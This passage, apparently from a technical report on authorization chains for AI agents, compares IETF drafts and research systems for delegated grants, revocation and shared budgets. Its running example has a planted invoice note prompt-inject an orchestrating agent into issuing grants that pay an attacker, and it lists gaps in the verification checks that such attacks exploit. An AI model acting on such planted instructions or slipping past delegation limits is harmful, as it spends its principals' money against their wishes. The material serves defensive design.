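The June draft drops the faulty rule by removing patterns from the built-in limits, along with regular expressions, CEL and negation. Niyikiza's status page listed this draft as the latest version in late June, and Asor's September draft still cites it. Patterns can return as registered extensions, and Niyikiza requires anyone who registers one to supply a comparison procedure that never wrongly accepts a child. This requirement is right, but the faulty March rule was supposed to meet it too.

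The June procedure still tests the call against the last grant only, so an extension with a similar mistake would again let a child exceed its parent. A server can guard against this by testing the call against every grant as well as running the subset check. The extra test changes nothing if the comparison rules are correct, because the intersection then equals the last grant. If a rule is wrong, the test still denies any call that some grant in the chain doesn't permit. It requires only a few more evaluations per request, and it would have denied `/data/reports/q3.pdf` because the parent grant denies it.

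The faulty grants would still be useless with the extra test. No file matches both `/data/*` and `/data/reports/*`, so an agent granted the second pattern under the first couldn't read anything. Alice would get an error instead of a summary until someone rewrote the root grant. The error would be inconvenient, but it would reveal the mistake without exposing any files.

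## How a resource server verifies a chain

Comparing the two grants protects Alice's company only if both are genuine and belong together. An attacker who could forge the worker's grant, or use a copy of it, could easily pass the comparison.

Niyikiza's June draft gives a procedure for ruling this out. The payment server starts with a list of public keys it trusts to sign root grants, and refuses the request if any check fails.

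### From the trusted key to the last grant

The server first rejects oversized input, because otherwise anyone could tie it up by sending enormous chains. Niyikiza recommends limits of 64 KiB for a grant and 256 KiB for a chain. The server then verifies each grant's signature before fully interpreting its contents, so that an attacker can't stall the server with a malformed grant.

The root grant's signature must match a key on the server's list. If the server accepted whatever key came with the grant, an attacker could create a key pair, sign a root grant for unlimited payments and build a valid chain beneath it. The server must also decide for itself which signature methods to accept. A JSON Web Token has a field for its signature method, and one possible value is `none`. A server that relies on this field will accept a root grant with no signature.

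The root grant contains the orchestrating agent's public key, which the server uses to verify the worker's grant. The worker's grant in turn contains the worker's public key, which would verify the next grant, and so on down the chain. The server therefore needs to trust only one key in advance and doesn't have to know any of the agents. If it didn't check these signatures, anyone who had seen the root grant could attach their own grant to it. Many programs might see it, because grants travel through models' contexts, tool results and messages between agents.

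Each grant after the root also contains a SHA-256 hash of its parent, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the parent. Without the hash, someone could present a grant under a different parent with the same holder.

The server then checks depth. The root grant has a depth of 0, each further grant adds 1, and the root grant sets a maximum that agents can lower but not raise. Suppose Alice's company sets the maximum to 1, so that the worker can't delegate. If the server ignored depth, the attacker could use the note to persuade the worker to sign a third grant to the attacker's agent, which could then make payments directly. But Niyikiza warns against setting the maximum too low, because agents that can't issue a narrower grant may share a broad one instead.

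Every grant in the chain must also be unexpired, and none may outlast its parent. If the server checked only the last grant's expiry, the orchestrating agent could use its one-hour root grant to sign another that lasts until next year.

The subset check comes next. Without it, an agent with a limit of 500 euros could issue a grant for 5,000.

### The call and the proof

The server next checks that the last grant permits the requested tool and all of the arguments. A server that checked only the tool's name would let the worker make payments above the 500-euro limit. The 480-euro payment to the attacker passes the full check because it is under the limit and the worker's grant allows any payee.

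A permitted argument can still refer to the wrong resource. The file server might approve `/data/invoices/latest.pdf` even if that name is a link to a payroll file in another folder. Niyikiza leaves finding the correct resource to the tool.

The final step is proof of possession. For each call, the worker signs a short statement containing the time, the grant's identifier, the tool and the exact arguments. The server verifies this signature with the public key in the last grant. Without this check, anyone with a copy of the chain could use it.

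The server also compares the arguments in the statement with those in the request. Otherwise, someone who intercepted a genuine request to pay a supplier could change the account number and reuse the worker's signature. Both sides first convert the arguments to a standard form, so that 480 and 480.0 count as the same amount.

Niyikiza recommends that servers accept statements timed within 30 seconds of their own clock, so a captured statement stays usable for about a minute. Repeating a request to read a report does little harm, but a repeated payment costs money, so the server must remember which statements it has accepted for irreversible actions. If two payment servers accept the same chain, they must either share this record or require each statement to identify the server it is for. Otherwise an attacker could get the same invoice paid once at each.

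The orchestrating agent can also present only the root grant and pay an invoice without involving a worker. Niyikiza's March draft offered a way to prevent this. It separated delegation tokens, which only let their holder issue further tokens, from execution tokens, which let their holder call tools, and it required an agent to hold the two types under different keys. The June draft drops this distinction and only advises using separate keys for planning and for calling tools. Under the old rule, Alice's company could have stopped the agent that reads every invoice from paying any of them, though that agent could still have signed a bad grant for a worker.

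### Moving a grant to a broader parent

Suppose the orchestrating agent holds a second root grant, for buying equipment, which lasts all day, covers the same files and allows payments of up to 10,000 euros. The attacker's note again leads the agent to set a 5,000-euro limit in the worker's grant, and the agent issues this grant under the invoice grant, which allows only 500 euros. The worker, which has also read the note, presents its grant with the equipment grant as the parent.

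| Check on the worker's grant | With the invoice grant | With the equipment grant |
|---|---|---|
| Signature matches the key in the parent | Passes | Passes |
| Depth | Passes | Passes |
| Expiry | Passes | Passes |
| Permissions lie within the parent's | Fails | Passes |
| Hash matches the parent | Passes | Fails |

The signature passes in both columns because both root grants contain the orchestrating agent's key. Only the hash check detects the substitution. The worker can't replace the hash, because any change to its grant would invalidate the orchestrating agent's signature.

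The hash matters even when the worker's grant fits within both parents. If the grant's limit were 400 euros, moving it to the other parent wouldn't let the worker spend more, but the company's records would attribute the payment to equipment, and cancelling the invoice task wouldn't stop the payment. Niyikiza's March draft presented the hash mainly as protection against looser limits, while the June draft emphasises this loss of context.

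The attacker would do better to persuade the orchestrating agent to issue the 5,000-euro grant under the equipment grant. The hash and everything else would then match. Using a separate agent for each task, with its own key and root grant, would prevent this, because the agent reading the invoices would have no equipment grant to use.

### Using a copied chain

Suppose another of the company's agents, which books meeting rooms, finds a copy of the invoice worker's chain in a shared log. An attacker has persuaded it to try to make a payment. It has several options:

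- It can send the chain with a proof signed by its own key. The payment server refuses because that key isn't in the last grant.
- It can remove the worker's grant and present the root grant alone. It would then need the orchestrating agent's key to sign the proof.
- It can add a third grant to itself. The worker's key would have to sign that grant.
- It can copy one of the worker's proofs along with the chain. This would allow only an exact repeat of that payment, which the server refuses because it has already accepted the proof.

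On the OAuth group's mailing list, Neil (2026) asked what would stop the last agent in a chain from replaying the root grant to an agent further up. Neil noted that issuing a narrower grant leaves its parent valid, and correctly read the draft as requiring proof of possession only for the last grant. But a root grant presented alone is itself the last grant, so using it requires the orchestrating agent's key. The replay therefore works only if the agent that receives it skips the full check and accepts the grant without proof.

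Neil's point about parents also matters without a replay, because the orchestrating agent still holds its broad grant and can use it after issuing the worker a narrow one.

The copying agent would succeed if it could obtain the worker's private key. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes keeping keys in a wallet, a separate process that signs for the agent without revealing the key to the language model, so a prompt injection can't make the model reveal it. The paper also recommends giving the same message for every refusal, so that an attacker can't learn the wallet's rules by trial and error. But a manipulated worker can still ask the wallet to sign a proof for a bad payment, and the wallet will sign it unless its rules forbid it.

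### A missing key in Asor's draft

Asor's eight-step procedure makes mostly the same checks. The first step requires the server to verify the signature on every grant, using a trusted root key for the root grant, but doesn't specify which key must verify the others. Version 01, published in September 2026 and apparently still the latest in early October, leaves this open.

The draft requires each grant to include a hash of its parent, but anyone with a copy of the parent can compute that hash. The hash identifies which parent the new grant refers to but doesn't show that the parent's holder wrote the new grant.

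Suppose a stranger obtains a copy of Alice's root grant. The stranger computes its hash, writes a grant for payments of up to 500 euros and makes their own key the holder's key. They sign the grant with that same key. A server that accepted any valid signature on a grant below the root would then find that:

1. the root grant verifies under the trusted key and the stranger's grant verifies under the stranger's key;
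2. the hash matches the root grant;
3. the depth is correct;
4. the permissions lie within the root grant's;
5. neither grant has expired;
6. the stranger can prove possession of the key in the last grant;
7. nobody has revoked either grant;
8. the last grant permits the payment.

The server would pay, even though no agent at Alice's company had delegated anything to the stranger. Under Niyikiza's procedure, the server rejects the stranger's grant because its signature doesn't match the orchestrating agent's key.

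A careful programmer would probably add the missing rule without being told to, but the server needs the signer's full public key to verify a signature. Asor's grants contain only a hash of the holder's public key, and the draft doesn't specify where the server should get the full key. The obvious fix is to include the signer's public key with each grant and have the server check that the key's hash matches the one in the parent grant. Asor provides test chains that a correct program must refuse, including some with the wrong parent. The published list of test categories doesn't include a grant signed by the wrong agent, which would be a useful addition.

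The drafts also differ in ways that could make two servers disagree about the same chain:

| | Niyikiza, June 2026 | Asor, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Key that must verify a further grant | The key in its parent | Not specified |
| Meaning of a maximum depth of 1 | The root grant and one more | The root grant only |
| Lower maximum set by an agent | Binds later agents | Has no effect |
| What the proof of possession covers | Tool and arguments | Web address and type of request |

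Programmers could easily miss the difference in the second row, because both drafts call the field `del_max_depth`. The third row follows from Asor's depth check, which compares the chain's length only with the root grant's maximum. An agent may write a lower maximum into a worker's grant to stop further delegation, but no step checks the worker's later grants against that lower maximum.

The last row matters when the request passes through another program on its way to the server. Asor uses DPoP, an existing OAuth standard for proof of possession. Niyikiza notes that a DPoP proof covers a web address and a method such as "GET" or "POST". If the payee and amount are in the body of the request, that program, if compromised, could change both without invalidating the proof.

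### Asking an authorization server at each step

With token exchange, each agent returns to the authorization server to delegate, and the resource server relies on the resulting token. A resource server can verify a chain of holder-signed grants without contacting the authorization server, so designers call this offline verification.

Verifying a chain of six grants offline takes five hashes and seven signature checks, one for each grant and one for the proof. Neither Niyikiza nor Asor reports timings, but an ordinary server can typically check a signature in a fraction of a millisecond. The chain's size may be a bigger problem than the time. Niyikiza estimates 1 to 4 KB per grant, or 6 to 24 KB for the chain, and common proxies reject requests with more than 4 to 8 KB of headers. The draft therefore advises sending the chain in the body of the request. Hassan's profile puts the chain in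 a header, so a long chain could exceed this limit unless its links are much smaller than Niyikiza's estimate.

Token exchange keeps requests small, but a chain with five delegations needs five trips to the authorization server. At 50 milliseconds each, they would take a quarter of a second. Subramanian and Sengupta consider a related delay, from asking an online service whether a token is still valid, and find it acceptable in most cases because network access is so widespread.

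Whether the delay matters depends on the job. Alice wouldn't notice if an enquiry delayed a payment by 50 milliseconds, but a worker that made the same enquiry before opening each of 10,000 files would wait more than eight minutes in total.

Offline verification also keeps working when the authorization server is down. Agents can continue to delegate until their grants expire, whereas token exchange stops at once. This advantage is smaller for payments, because payment servers that share a record of accepted proofs all depend on that record being available.

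The two approaches reveal information to different parties. Niyikiza's grants are signed but not encrypted, so a bank that receives Alice's chain can see the company's folder names, spending limits and division of work between agents. Token exchange can give the bank a single token with only the details it needs, but reveals every delegation to the authorization server. If Alice's company runs that server, token exchange is probably more private.

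The two methods also require trust in different parties. With offline verification, the payment server relies on each agent in the chain to have set sensible limits. Niyikiza acknowledges that a "compromised or misdirected" agent can narrow a grant in ways that satisfy every rule but still help an attacker. With token exchange, the payment server relies on the authorization server to have limited each token properly and recorded the right agents. Liu and colleagues object that the authorization server writes this record without cryptographic confirmation from the delegating agent.

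A compromised authorization server is disastrous either way, since it can issue itself a root grant for anything. Offline chains still preserve better evidence, because the authorization server can't forge the orchestrating agent's signature.

The one advantage of token exchange against persuasion is that the authorization server receives each proposed grant before issuing it. Ordinary code on the server could reject the grant with the open payee or refer it to Alice, but only if the server is configured to do so. A server that checks only whether the orchestrating agent may delegate would issue the same bad grant.

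A company can combine offline verification with an online delegation server, which Asor describes as "halves of one design". Asor requires a resource server to check any chain it receives, even when an online server issued the grants. It would make sense for Alice's company to verify every chain offline and contact an online server only before payments, because mistakes there are the most expensive and the delay matters least.

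### Where to run the check

The software that runs an agent can check a call before sending it, which catches honest mistakes early. But the payment server can't verify that this happened, and an attacker who takes over the agent's machine can disable the check.

A gateway, a program that receives requests on behalf of several services, is harder for the agent to bypass. It also lets a company protect old services that can't read a chain. But the services behind it must refuse requests from anywhere else, and the gateway needs its own credentials to use those services. If those credentials give it full access to every service, the gateway is in the same position as Tymshare's compiler, and an error in its checks could expose everything behind it.

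The gateway and the service must also interpret each request the same way. Suppose a request includes the `payee` field twice, first with a genuine supplier and then with the attacker. The gateway might check the first value while the payment server uses the second. Asor requires servers to reject grants with duplicate field names, and a gateway should apply the same rule to requests.

The resource server is usually the best place for the final check, because it performs the action, knows which file or account each name refers to, and can apply the user's current rights. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* describes a design based on this principle that AWS published in August 2026.

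In the AWS example, sales and finance employees use the same agent to look up customer information. When an employee signs in, the resulting token includes their department. AgentCore Runtime, the service that runs the agent, validates the token and can reject a request before it reaches the agent. The agent's requests to other services then include the employee's details. The DynamoDB database can release only that department's records, and Salesforce applies its own sharing rules for the individual employee. If the agent reads a planted instruction to collect payment records while working for a salesperson, the database denies the request.

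Documents in Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases have weaker protection. The example filters them by department label, and AWS notes that this filter runs at the application layer. For stricter isolation, AWS recommends separate knowledge bases with their own access policies.

According to Help Net Security, AWS engineers claim of their design that "no amount of prompt manipulation can bypass those boundaries". This is plausible for boundaries that the underlying services enforce, provided the company has configured them correctly. But those boundaries depend on the employee's rights, not on the task. If Alice may pay any supplier, her agent may too, even when she has only asked it to summarize a report. In the earlier formula, the design applies Alice's rights and the server's policy, and a delegation chain adds the limits for a particular task, so Alice's company would benefit from having both.

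To combine them, the payment server must identify the user whose rights it should look up. Asor's grants, unlike Niyikiza's, identify the user in a subject field. But none of the eight steps requires the subject to stay the same along the chain, so an agent could change it from Alice to her manager. The server should therefore take the user's identity from the root grant, which an agent can't change.

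### Drafts and deployments

Standards bodies have not settled on a format for these chains. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) counts several dozen individual drafts that address some part of agent identity or delegation. The IETF's OAuth group revised its charter in June 2026 to cover agents acting on behalf of users. Its WIMSE group, which works on identifying software across different systems, met to discuss agents the same month and was considering whether to adopt work on their authentication and authorization.

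Niyikiza asked the OAuth group in June to review the proposal, which was still an individual submission according to its status page. Asor's draft, addressed to WIMSE, is also an individual submission. It aims to meet a requirement in a third, Reece's *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (2026). Asor says the intention is to converge with Niyikiza's format, which would be welcome because the two drafts treat depth so differently.

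Other proposals would extend tokens that services already pass among themselves. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds the acting agent's identity to a token that also identifies the user. This would help a server apply Alice's rights and record which agent made the request, but the identities alone don't limit what the agent may do.

Some software for verifying chains already exists. Niyikiza's company, Tenuo, has a reference implementation that can issue and verify grants, and Asor provides an open library called attenu-guard. Neither draft names an organisation that uses its format in production. The AWS design uses services that are already commercially available.

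A company that adopts one of the chain formats now will probably have to rewrite its software, because the formats are still changing. Niyikiza's March draft required every grant to state whether it was a delegation token or an execution token, so a server that follows that draft would refuse every grant written to the June rules.

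## Revocation, shared budgets and parallel sub-agents

Suppose the authorization server signs Alice's root grant at 10:00 and the orchestrating agent signs the worker's grant at 10:05. At 10:10, Alice notices the changed bank details and cancels the job. Every signature and hash in the chain is still correct, and the worker's grant doesn't expire until 10:35, so a payment server that hasn't received the cancellation will keep paying.

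A chain can also go out of date because Alice loses the right to approve payments, or because the company discovers that someone has manipulated an agent in the middle of the chain. Surapani and colleagues list further reasons to withdraw an agent's authority, including a change of model and an abnormal pattern of calls. They note that a grant can outlive its task or run out halfway through, because it expires at a set time rather than when the task ends. In their example of a flight-booking agent, the authority to pay should end when the user cancels, but they found no standardized mechanism for this.

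### How long a revoked grant keeps working

Revoking a grant means withdrawing it before it expires. Asor recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes for the last grants in a chain, so that most outdated grants expire on their own. For longer-lived grants, an issuer can publish a status list showing which grants it has revoked, and resource servers can keep a copy. A company that needs revocation to take effect immediately can use an online server that tracks every delegation.

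The exposure window is the time between a revocation and the moment the resource server stops accepting the grant. The table compares the windows under these assumptions:

- Alice is equally likely to cancel at any moment, and the orchestrating agent issues no more grants after she does.
- The authorization server takes one minute to publish a change to the status list, and the payment server downloads the list every five minutes.
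- With live lookup, a cancellation takes one second to reach the database that the payment server queries.
- The worker makes ten payments a minute.

| Method | Average window | Longest window | Most payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry only, 30-minute grant | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 300 |
| Expiry only, two-minute grant | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Cached status list | 3.5 minutes | 6 minutes | 60 |
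| Live lookup | 1 second | 1 second | 1 |

At 500 euros each, the payments in the last column could cost the company 150,000, 10,000, 30,000 or 500 euros. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) suggests a general formula for this exposure, v(TTL + δ), where v is the rate of operations, TTL is how long a server may rely on old information, and δ is how long an update takes to arrive. For the status list, this gives 10 × (5 + 1) = 60 payments.

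Two-minute grants work better than the status list here, but only because the orchestrating agent stops issuing them. If it ignores the cancellation, perhaps because of instructions in the attacker's note, it can sign new two-minute grants until the root grant expires at 11:00. The company therefore also needs a short root grant, which the authorization server renews only while the task is active. With a five-minute root grant, the agent could continue for at most five minutes after the cancellation, because no grant may outlast its parent.

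If the payment server can't download the status list, it can keep using its old copy, which extends the window in which a revoked grant still works, or refuse payments, which lets anyone who can block downloads stop the company paying its suppliers. Asor also doesn't require grants, including child grants, to reference a status list, so a persuaded agent could sign a grant that nobody can revoke individually. If the root grant has a reference, the company could still revoke that grant, which would invalidate the child grant too because the server checks every link in the chain.

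Live lookup almost closes the window but gives up the main benefits of offline verification, so it is still best kept for payments.

### Cutting off a branch

Revoking a grant also stops everything issued beneath it, because the chain behind each of those lower grants includes the revoked one. If the company revokes the root grant, the orchestrating agent and all its workers lose their authority under that grant. If it revokes only the worker's grant, the orchestrating agent can immediately sign another. When an agent has been manipulated, the company should therefore revoke the grant the agent holds, not just the bad grants it has signed.

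Revocation works only if the resource server checks every link in the delegation chain for revocation. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) builds this check into its system. A wrapper around the agent's tools requests a signed token for each call, and a gateway checks the token before forwarding the call. In the paper's banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and permits one call. An agent can delegate its token to another agent in the same session, but the new token must keep the same action and resource, can't have a larger budget or a later expiry, and must allow fewer further delegations.

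The gateway starts with the last token and works back to the root. At each step, it checks the signature, whether the token has a revocation on record, and whether the token stays within its parent's limits as recorded at the time of delegation. It never reuses an earlier result, because a server that verified Alice's chain at 10:05 and cached the result would still accept the chain at 10:11, after she had revoked it. Verifying a three-level chain took a median of 151 microseconds, so repeating the check adds little delay. However, the gateway can't reject a revoked token until it receives the revocation.

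### Tightening a limit after delegation

Suppose the company lowers the orchestrating agent's limit from 500 to 100 euros at 10:10, after that agent has given the worker a limit of 400. The worker's limit still passes a check against the snapshot, which records the old limit of 500, so a reduction doesn't affect tokens that already exist. The snapshot's one advantage is that a child token too broad for its parent doesn't become valid if the parent's limit later rises.

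The company can solve this by revoking the parent and issuing a narrower replacement. The worker's chain then fails the revocation check, and the worker needs a new token. It might be simpler to let the old tokens expire when they last only 30 seconds, like AgentCap's payment tokens, but the company should revoke the thirty-minute grants in Alice's case. The payment server could also apply the new limit in its own policy, which takes effect on the next request without any new grants.

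On the AgentDojo benchmark, AgentCap cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 33.2 percent to zero, while the share of user tasks completed in runs without an attack fell by 7.2 percentage points. Revocation probably contributed little to the drop in successful attacks. AgentCap also checks where important arguments came from and refuses a payee that appears only in untrusted text. That rule would have stopped the 480-euro payment, but like a fixed supplier list, it would also block some genuine new suppliers. The tests used the same attacks with and without AgentCap, so they don't show how well it would work against an attacker who adapts.

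### An agent with two sources of authority

Suppose the worker also pays invoices for Alice's colleague Ben, whose own agent has given it a separate grant. When Alice cancels, the worker should lose the authority it received from her and keep what it received from Ben.

Liu, Yu and Jiang draw such delegations as arrows that start from trusted roots. If G is the whole diagram and reach(G) is the set of agents that someone can reach from a root by following the arrows, revoking the arrow *e* should remove authority from:

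T(*e*) = reach(G) \ reach(G without *e*)

The backslash means "except", so T(*e*) contains exactly the agents for which every path from a root used *e*. The worker isn't in this set, because its path through Ben's agent remains. The rule works only when one valid path is enough, so it would be wrong for a payment that needs approval from both Alice and Ben.

Simpler methods can stop too much or too little. Stopping the worker and everything beneath it would also stop Ben's invoices. Stopping only the agents in the company's own records could miss an outside agent the worker had delegated to. Liu, Yu and Jiang compared the methods on 1,960 revocations in workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. Stopping everything beneath the revoked link was right in 35.7 percent of cases, and stopping only the agents in one organisation's records was right in 49.0 percent. The researchers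 designed these workflows themselves, so the figures don't show how common such mistakes are in practice.

Two revocations at once can cause another mistake. The worker has delegations from both Alice and Ben, so removing either one alone doesn't affect its authority. A program that calculates the effect of each removal separately and then combines the results will conclude that the worker keeps its authority, even though both delegations are gone. In tests on random diagrams, this method failed to stop at least one agent in about 21 percent of cases.

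A payment server that receives a full chain with each request can avoid these errors without a diagram. It refuses Alice's chain because it contains a revoked link, and accepts Ben's because it doesn't. The diagram is more useful to a system that keeps a list of authorized agents, or to a security team that needs to know who can still act.

But if the attacker's note has misled the worker itself, the worker could still pay the attacker under Ben's grant after losing Alice's. In that case, the company should revoke every permission the worker holds, regardless of who granted it.

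### Restricting a branch after a warning

A company may not want to revoke a grant on suspicion alone. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) proposes leaving the grants in force but reducing what they currently permit. After a security warning, a trusted policy puts the affected branch into a restricted mode or a stricter "jail" mode. The system then allows only actions that both the mode and the grants permit, so a warning can remove permissions but never add any.

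In one example, a user delegates to agent A, which delegates to B, which delegates to C, and C may read and write a file. If a monitor reports a problem with A, the policy might let C continue reading but refuse its writes, even though C's own credentials haven't changed. If C reads malicious text, the policy can also restrict only the part of B's work that depends on C. The system refuses a request if the security information needed to decide it is missing or too old.

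If a filter flagged the altered invoice at Alice's company, Agent-ZTA would let the payment server refuse payments from the invoice branch while the workers continued reading files. Lifting the restriction would require no new grants. But Agent-ZTA relies on someone or something else to detect the attack, and Khan and Syed report no experiments. Choosing the right branch to restrict is also difficult, because the orchestrating agent had read the attacker's note before it signed the grants for both the invoice worker and the report worker. The two workers are on separate branches, so a policy that follows only the delegations would leave the report worker unrestricted.

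AgentCap keeps a trust score for each agent and automatically restricts the agent when the score falls. The score starts at 0.8, and each anomaly, such as a refused call, reduces it by 30 percent. Three anomalies in a row lower it to 0.274, and the agent loses all its authority. The banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for a payment, so with the default settings a single anomaly blocks new payment tokens. Each normal outcome closes only 1 percent of the gap between the score and 1, so returning to 0.8 after one anomaly takes 79 normal outcomes. An attacker could therefore delay payments by getting the agent to attempt one forbidden call. A payment to the attacker that passed every check would count as a normal outcome and raise the score, unless something else flagged it.

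### Ten workers and one payment

Suppose the company's root grant instead permits a single payment of up to 500 euros. In the note, the attacker claims that an overdue bill of 5,000 euros must be paid in ten instalments. The orchestrating agent accepts this claim and gives each of ten workers a signed grant for one payment of up to 500 euros.

Each worker's grant permits no more than the root grant, so all ten chains pass the subset check. The payment server counts payments separately for each worker's grant and finds only one per grant, so the attacker receives 5,000 euros. The orchestrating agent still holds the root grant and could pay another 500 euros itself.

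Attenuation limits each worker's budget to the parent's budget, but it doesn't limit their sum, so *n* workers can together have up to *n* times the parent's budget. AgentCap's budget rule has the same form. If each of the ten workers could delegate to ten more, those hundred agents could spend 50,000 euros. A limit on depth would prevent that, but the original ten could still spend 5,000 euros. Asor acknowledges that the token format doesn't limit how many children a grant can have, and leaves any such limit to the issuer's infrastructure.

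Checking the call against every grant in the chain doesn't help either, because a worker's chain doesn't contain the other nine workers' grants. The payment server needs information from outside the chain.

### Keeping track of the total

The company could divide the budget when it issues the grants, keep a shared counter, or send every payment through one spending service.

| Remedy | What someone must record | Coordination needed | Main weakness |
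|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the budget at issue | What the issuer has given out, and what each worker has spent | None between workers | The payment server can't verify the division |
| Shared counter | Total spent and reserved under the root grant | Every payment server uses the same counter | Payments stop if the counter is unavailable |
| Spending service | All payments and their outcomes | Every agent pays through the service | An error in the service can affect every payment |

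The orchestrating agent's harness could divide the budget by giving each of the ten workers 50 of the 500 euros. This suits offline verification because the workers can spend independently. However, no worker could pay a 60-euro invoice, even if the other nine had spent nothing. The harness must also subtract each share from what the orchestrating agent may still spend. If it lets the model choose the budgets without checking their sum, the attacker can get 5,000 euros as before.

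A shared counter avoids stranding money. All ten chains contain the same root grant, so the payment server can add up the payments under that grant's identifier. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) stresses that checking the remaining budget and reserving part of it must be one indivisible step. Otherwise, two workers could both find the same 500 euros available and both spend it. The server could also keep a counter for each later grant, which would limit the combined spending of a worker and its own sub-agents.

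The counter is harder to maintain when the workers use several banks, because every bank would have to check it before paying. A spending service is probably better in that case. It holds the only credentials for making payments, so it can keep a total without the banks' cooperation and refuse to pay the same invoice twice. For a company with one payment server, a counter on that server seems simplest.

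### When nobody knows whether a payment went through

Suppose a worker sends a payment of 480 euros and gets no reply. The bank may or may not have paid. If the counter releases the money, another worker could spend it again, but if it holds the money indefinitely, genuine invoices may go unpaid. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request and its unknown outcome until the bank can confirm what happened.

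They also recommend that a retry use the same identifier as the original request, so the bank can recognise a duplicate. This is standard practice in distributed systems, but it assumes that a retry repeats the same request. After a timeout, a language model may instead split the payment into two of 240 euros or try a different payment tool, and the new requests may have new identifiers. Linking the identifier to the invoice would help the company's own counter detect this.

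Revocation doesn't determine the outcome either. Alice's cancellation at 10:10 can block a retry, but it doesn't recall a payment the bank has already accepted. Revoking access to a folder prevents further reading but doesn't erase what the worker has copied. Some services can cancel a pending request, detect duplicates and report an outcome, while others can do only some of these. Zhou and Zhang consider it an open problem what a company can guarantee when one task depends on several such services.

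### Totals that don't add up

An agent's combined access to information also needs a limit. For example, an assistant with permission to read a calendar, location data, emails and contacts may infer a relationship that none of these sources reveals alone. Surapani and colleagues set seven requirements for agent authorization, and a limit on what an agent may learn by combining sources was the least satisfied. Of the ten families of mechanisms they assessed, eight provided no such limit and two provided only a partial one.

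A counter works for money because payments add up, but no similar total measures what ten workers learn by each reading part of a customer database. The company could limit the number of records they read under one root grant, which would catch bulk copying, but two records may be enough to reveal something Alice never meant her agents to find out.

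## Harm done within the granted permissions

Suppose the payment server checks every link in the chain, keeps a shared counter and looks up cancellations before it pays. The attacker now writes a note asking for only 450 euros, sent to a new account. The orchestrating agent treats the request as genuine and signs a narrow grant that lets the worker pay exactly 450 euros, only to that account, within the next ten minutes.

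The amount is below the root grant's limit of 500 euros, the root grant allows any payee, and the worker's grant expires before its parent. The keys and hashes match, the counter has room for the payment, and nobody has revoked anything, so the server pays the attacker.

### Two payments that look the same

Let *a* be the supplier's real account and *b* the attacker's. The root grant's set P₀ contains every payment of up to 500 euros to anyone, so both of these are true:

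{pay 450 euros to *a*} ⊆ P₀

{pay 450 euros to *b*} ⊆ P₀

An attenuation test checks only whether a grant's set of calls lies within its parent's. A server that relies on this test and accepts the grant for *a* must also accept the grant for *b*. Requiring narrower grants wouldn't help, because each set already contains a single call. To refuse one and accept the other, the server needs information about the two accounts that neither the worker's grant nor the root grant contains.

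Niyikiza acknowledges in the June IETF draft that a server can't detect misuse within a token's limits, and recommends rate limits, audit logs and monitoring of agents' behaviour. A rate limit won't stop a single payment, and a log mostly helps after the money has gone. Monitoring could flag a payment to an unfamiliar account, but a server that can recognise such an account could refuse the payment.

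A list of approved payees supplies the missing fact. In Niyikiza's format, the company could put this in the root grant:

```json
"pay_invoice": {
  "payee": {
    "constraint_type": "one_of",
    "values": ["supplier-1-account", "supplier-2-account"]
  },
  "amount": { "constraint_type": "range", "min": 0, "max": 500 }
}
```

The subset check then rejects the worker's grant, because the attacker's account isn't on the parent's list. The list would work equally well in the payment server's policy. It would be useless if it appeared only in the worker's grant, because the orchestrating agent writes that grant after reading the note.

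A dishonest supplier already on the list could still bill 450 euros for goods that never arrived. The server would need a purchase order or a delivery record to check the bill against before it could refuse that payment.

### What a DelegateGuard grant contains

DelegateGuard, the October 2026 system by Tran-Truong and colleagues that issues first grants from templates, is a useful test of how much such limits can achieve. It restricts which operations an agent may perform, what kinds of data it may handle and where it may send that data. A *label* marks a kind of data, such as confidential contract text. A *sink* is a place data can go, such as a reply to the user or an outside web address.

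In their example, a user wants a summary of a confidential contract. An orchestrating agent passes the formatting to a worker.

| Field | Orchestrating agent's grant | Worker's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Orchestrating agent | Worker |
| Purpose | `contract.summarize` | `contract.summarize/format` |
| Labels | Confidential contract text | Confidential contract text |
| Operations | Read, transform, transmit, delegate | Transform, transmit |
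| Sinks | Reply to the user, internal store | Reply to the user |
| Remaining delegations | At least one | Fewer than its parent |
| Revoked | No | No |

A program outside the model, called the monitor, checks every action that would move data. It permits the action only if the agent holds the grant, the action's purpose falls under the grant's, the grant lists the operation, the sink and all the labels, and nobody has revoked any grant in the chain. A further grant must stay within the same limits and allow fewer delegations. If the worker follows an instruction in the contract to send the text to an outside address, the monitor blocks the action because the worker's grant doesn't list that sink.

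The monitor makes each decision in one or two microseconds, partly because it never reads the text that an agent wants to send. It logs the kind of source that influenced an action, such as a tool's output or a message from another agent, but does not use this in its decisions.

### Forty-five attacks and ninety longer runs

Tran-Truong and colleagues built their own benchmark from five office workflows: sorting email, scheduling meetings, summarising contracts, reviewing code and writing customer notes. For each workflow, they planted instructions in three places (a tool's output, shared memory and a message from another agent). Each instruction had one of three goals: to send data outside, to give another agent excessive permissions, or to act after a revocation. This made 45 attacked cases, each paired with a benign control in which the agent needed to send something legitimate.

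The open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of these cases, respectively, and DelegateGuard blocked every proposal. The comparison without a monitor counted every proposal as executed, although the test made no real calls. Llama completed all five benign tasks in this test, while Qwen completed four and declined the other itself.

The researchers acknowledge that any correct implementation of the rules would have blocked every attack, because each one used a forbidden sink, a widened grant or a revoked grant. The perfect blocking rate therefore shows little more than that the rules were implemented correctly. The models' proposals are more useful as evidence that small models like these can't enforce such rules themselves.

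The team also ran 90 longer conversations with Qwen, half of them attacked and half benign. They used three arrangements of agents: a single worker, a planner and an executor in a chain, and two workers with shared memory. When the monitor refused an action, it returned the reason to the agent and allowed one retry. In one email task, Qwen then requested the same forbidden address again.

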